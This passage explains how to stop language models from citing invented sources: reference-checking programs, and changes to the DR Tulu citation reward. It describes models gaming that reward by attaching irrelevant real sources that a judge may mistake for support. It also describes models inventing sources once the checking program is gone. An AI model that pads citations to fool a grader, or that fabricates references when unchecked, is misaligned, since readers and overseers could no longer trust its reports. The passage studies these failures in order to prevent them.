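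### Blocking invented sources instead

Developers can prevent invented references without relying on penalties by having a program look up every reference before the answer is final and reject any that it can't match. Ansari proposes similar checks for conference submissions, covering each reference's existence, details and identifier. If a model can cite only documents it has retrieved, the program can also copy the authors and title from each document's record, which prevents most misattribution.

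This would remove the need for the 40 per cent of the DR Tulu citation reward that depends on matching retrieved documents. Moving that weight to the support score would raise the penalty for one misreported source among ten claims from 0.06 to 0.10, and the penalty for one partly supported claim from 0.02 to 0.033. Both faults would then count for more relative to the rest of the reward, although misreporting would still be penalised three times as heavily as partial support.

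A strict blocking program would also reject some real books and obscure articles that its catalogues lack. When a model has no search log to check against, the program could label such references unconfirmed instead of deleting them.

A model that can't invent a source may attach the closest real one instead. Software can catch an invented source, but detecting an irrelevant one requires reading it. Under the DR Tulu reward, an irrelevant source scores no worse than a missing citation, so the model loses nothing by adding one and gains if the judge mistakes it for partial support. Training should therefore penalise a bad citation more than a missing one.

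A model that has always had a lookup program to catch invented sources may invent them when it runs without one. A developer could reduce this risk by deducting points whenever the program blocks a reference during training. The deduction could be fairly large, since checking references against the search log rarely flags a genuine one.
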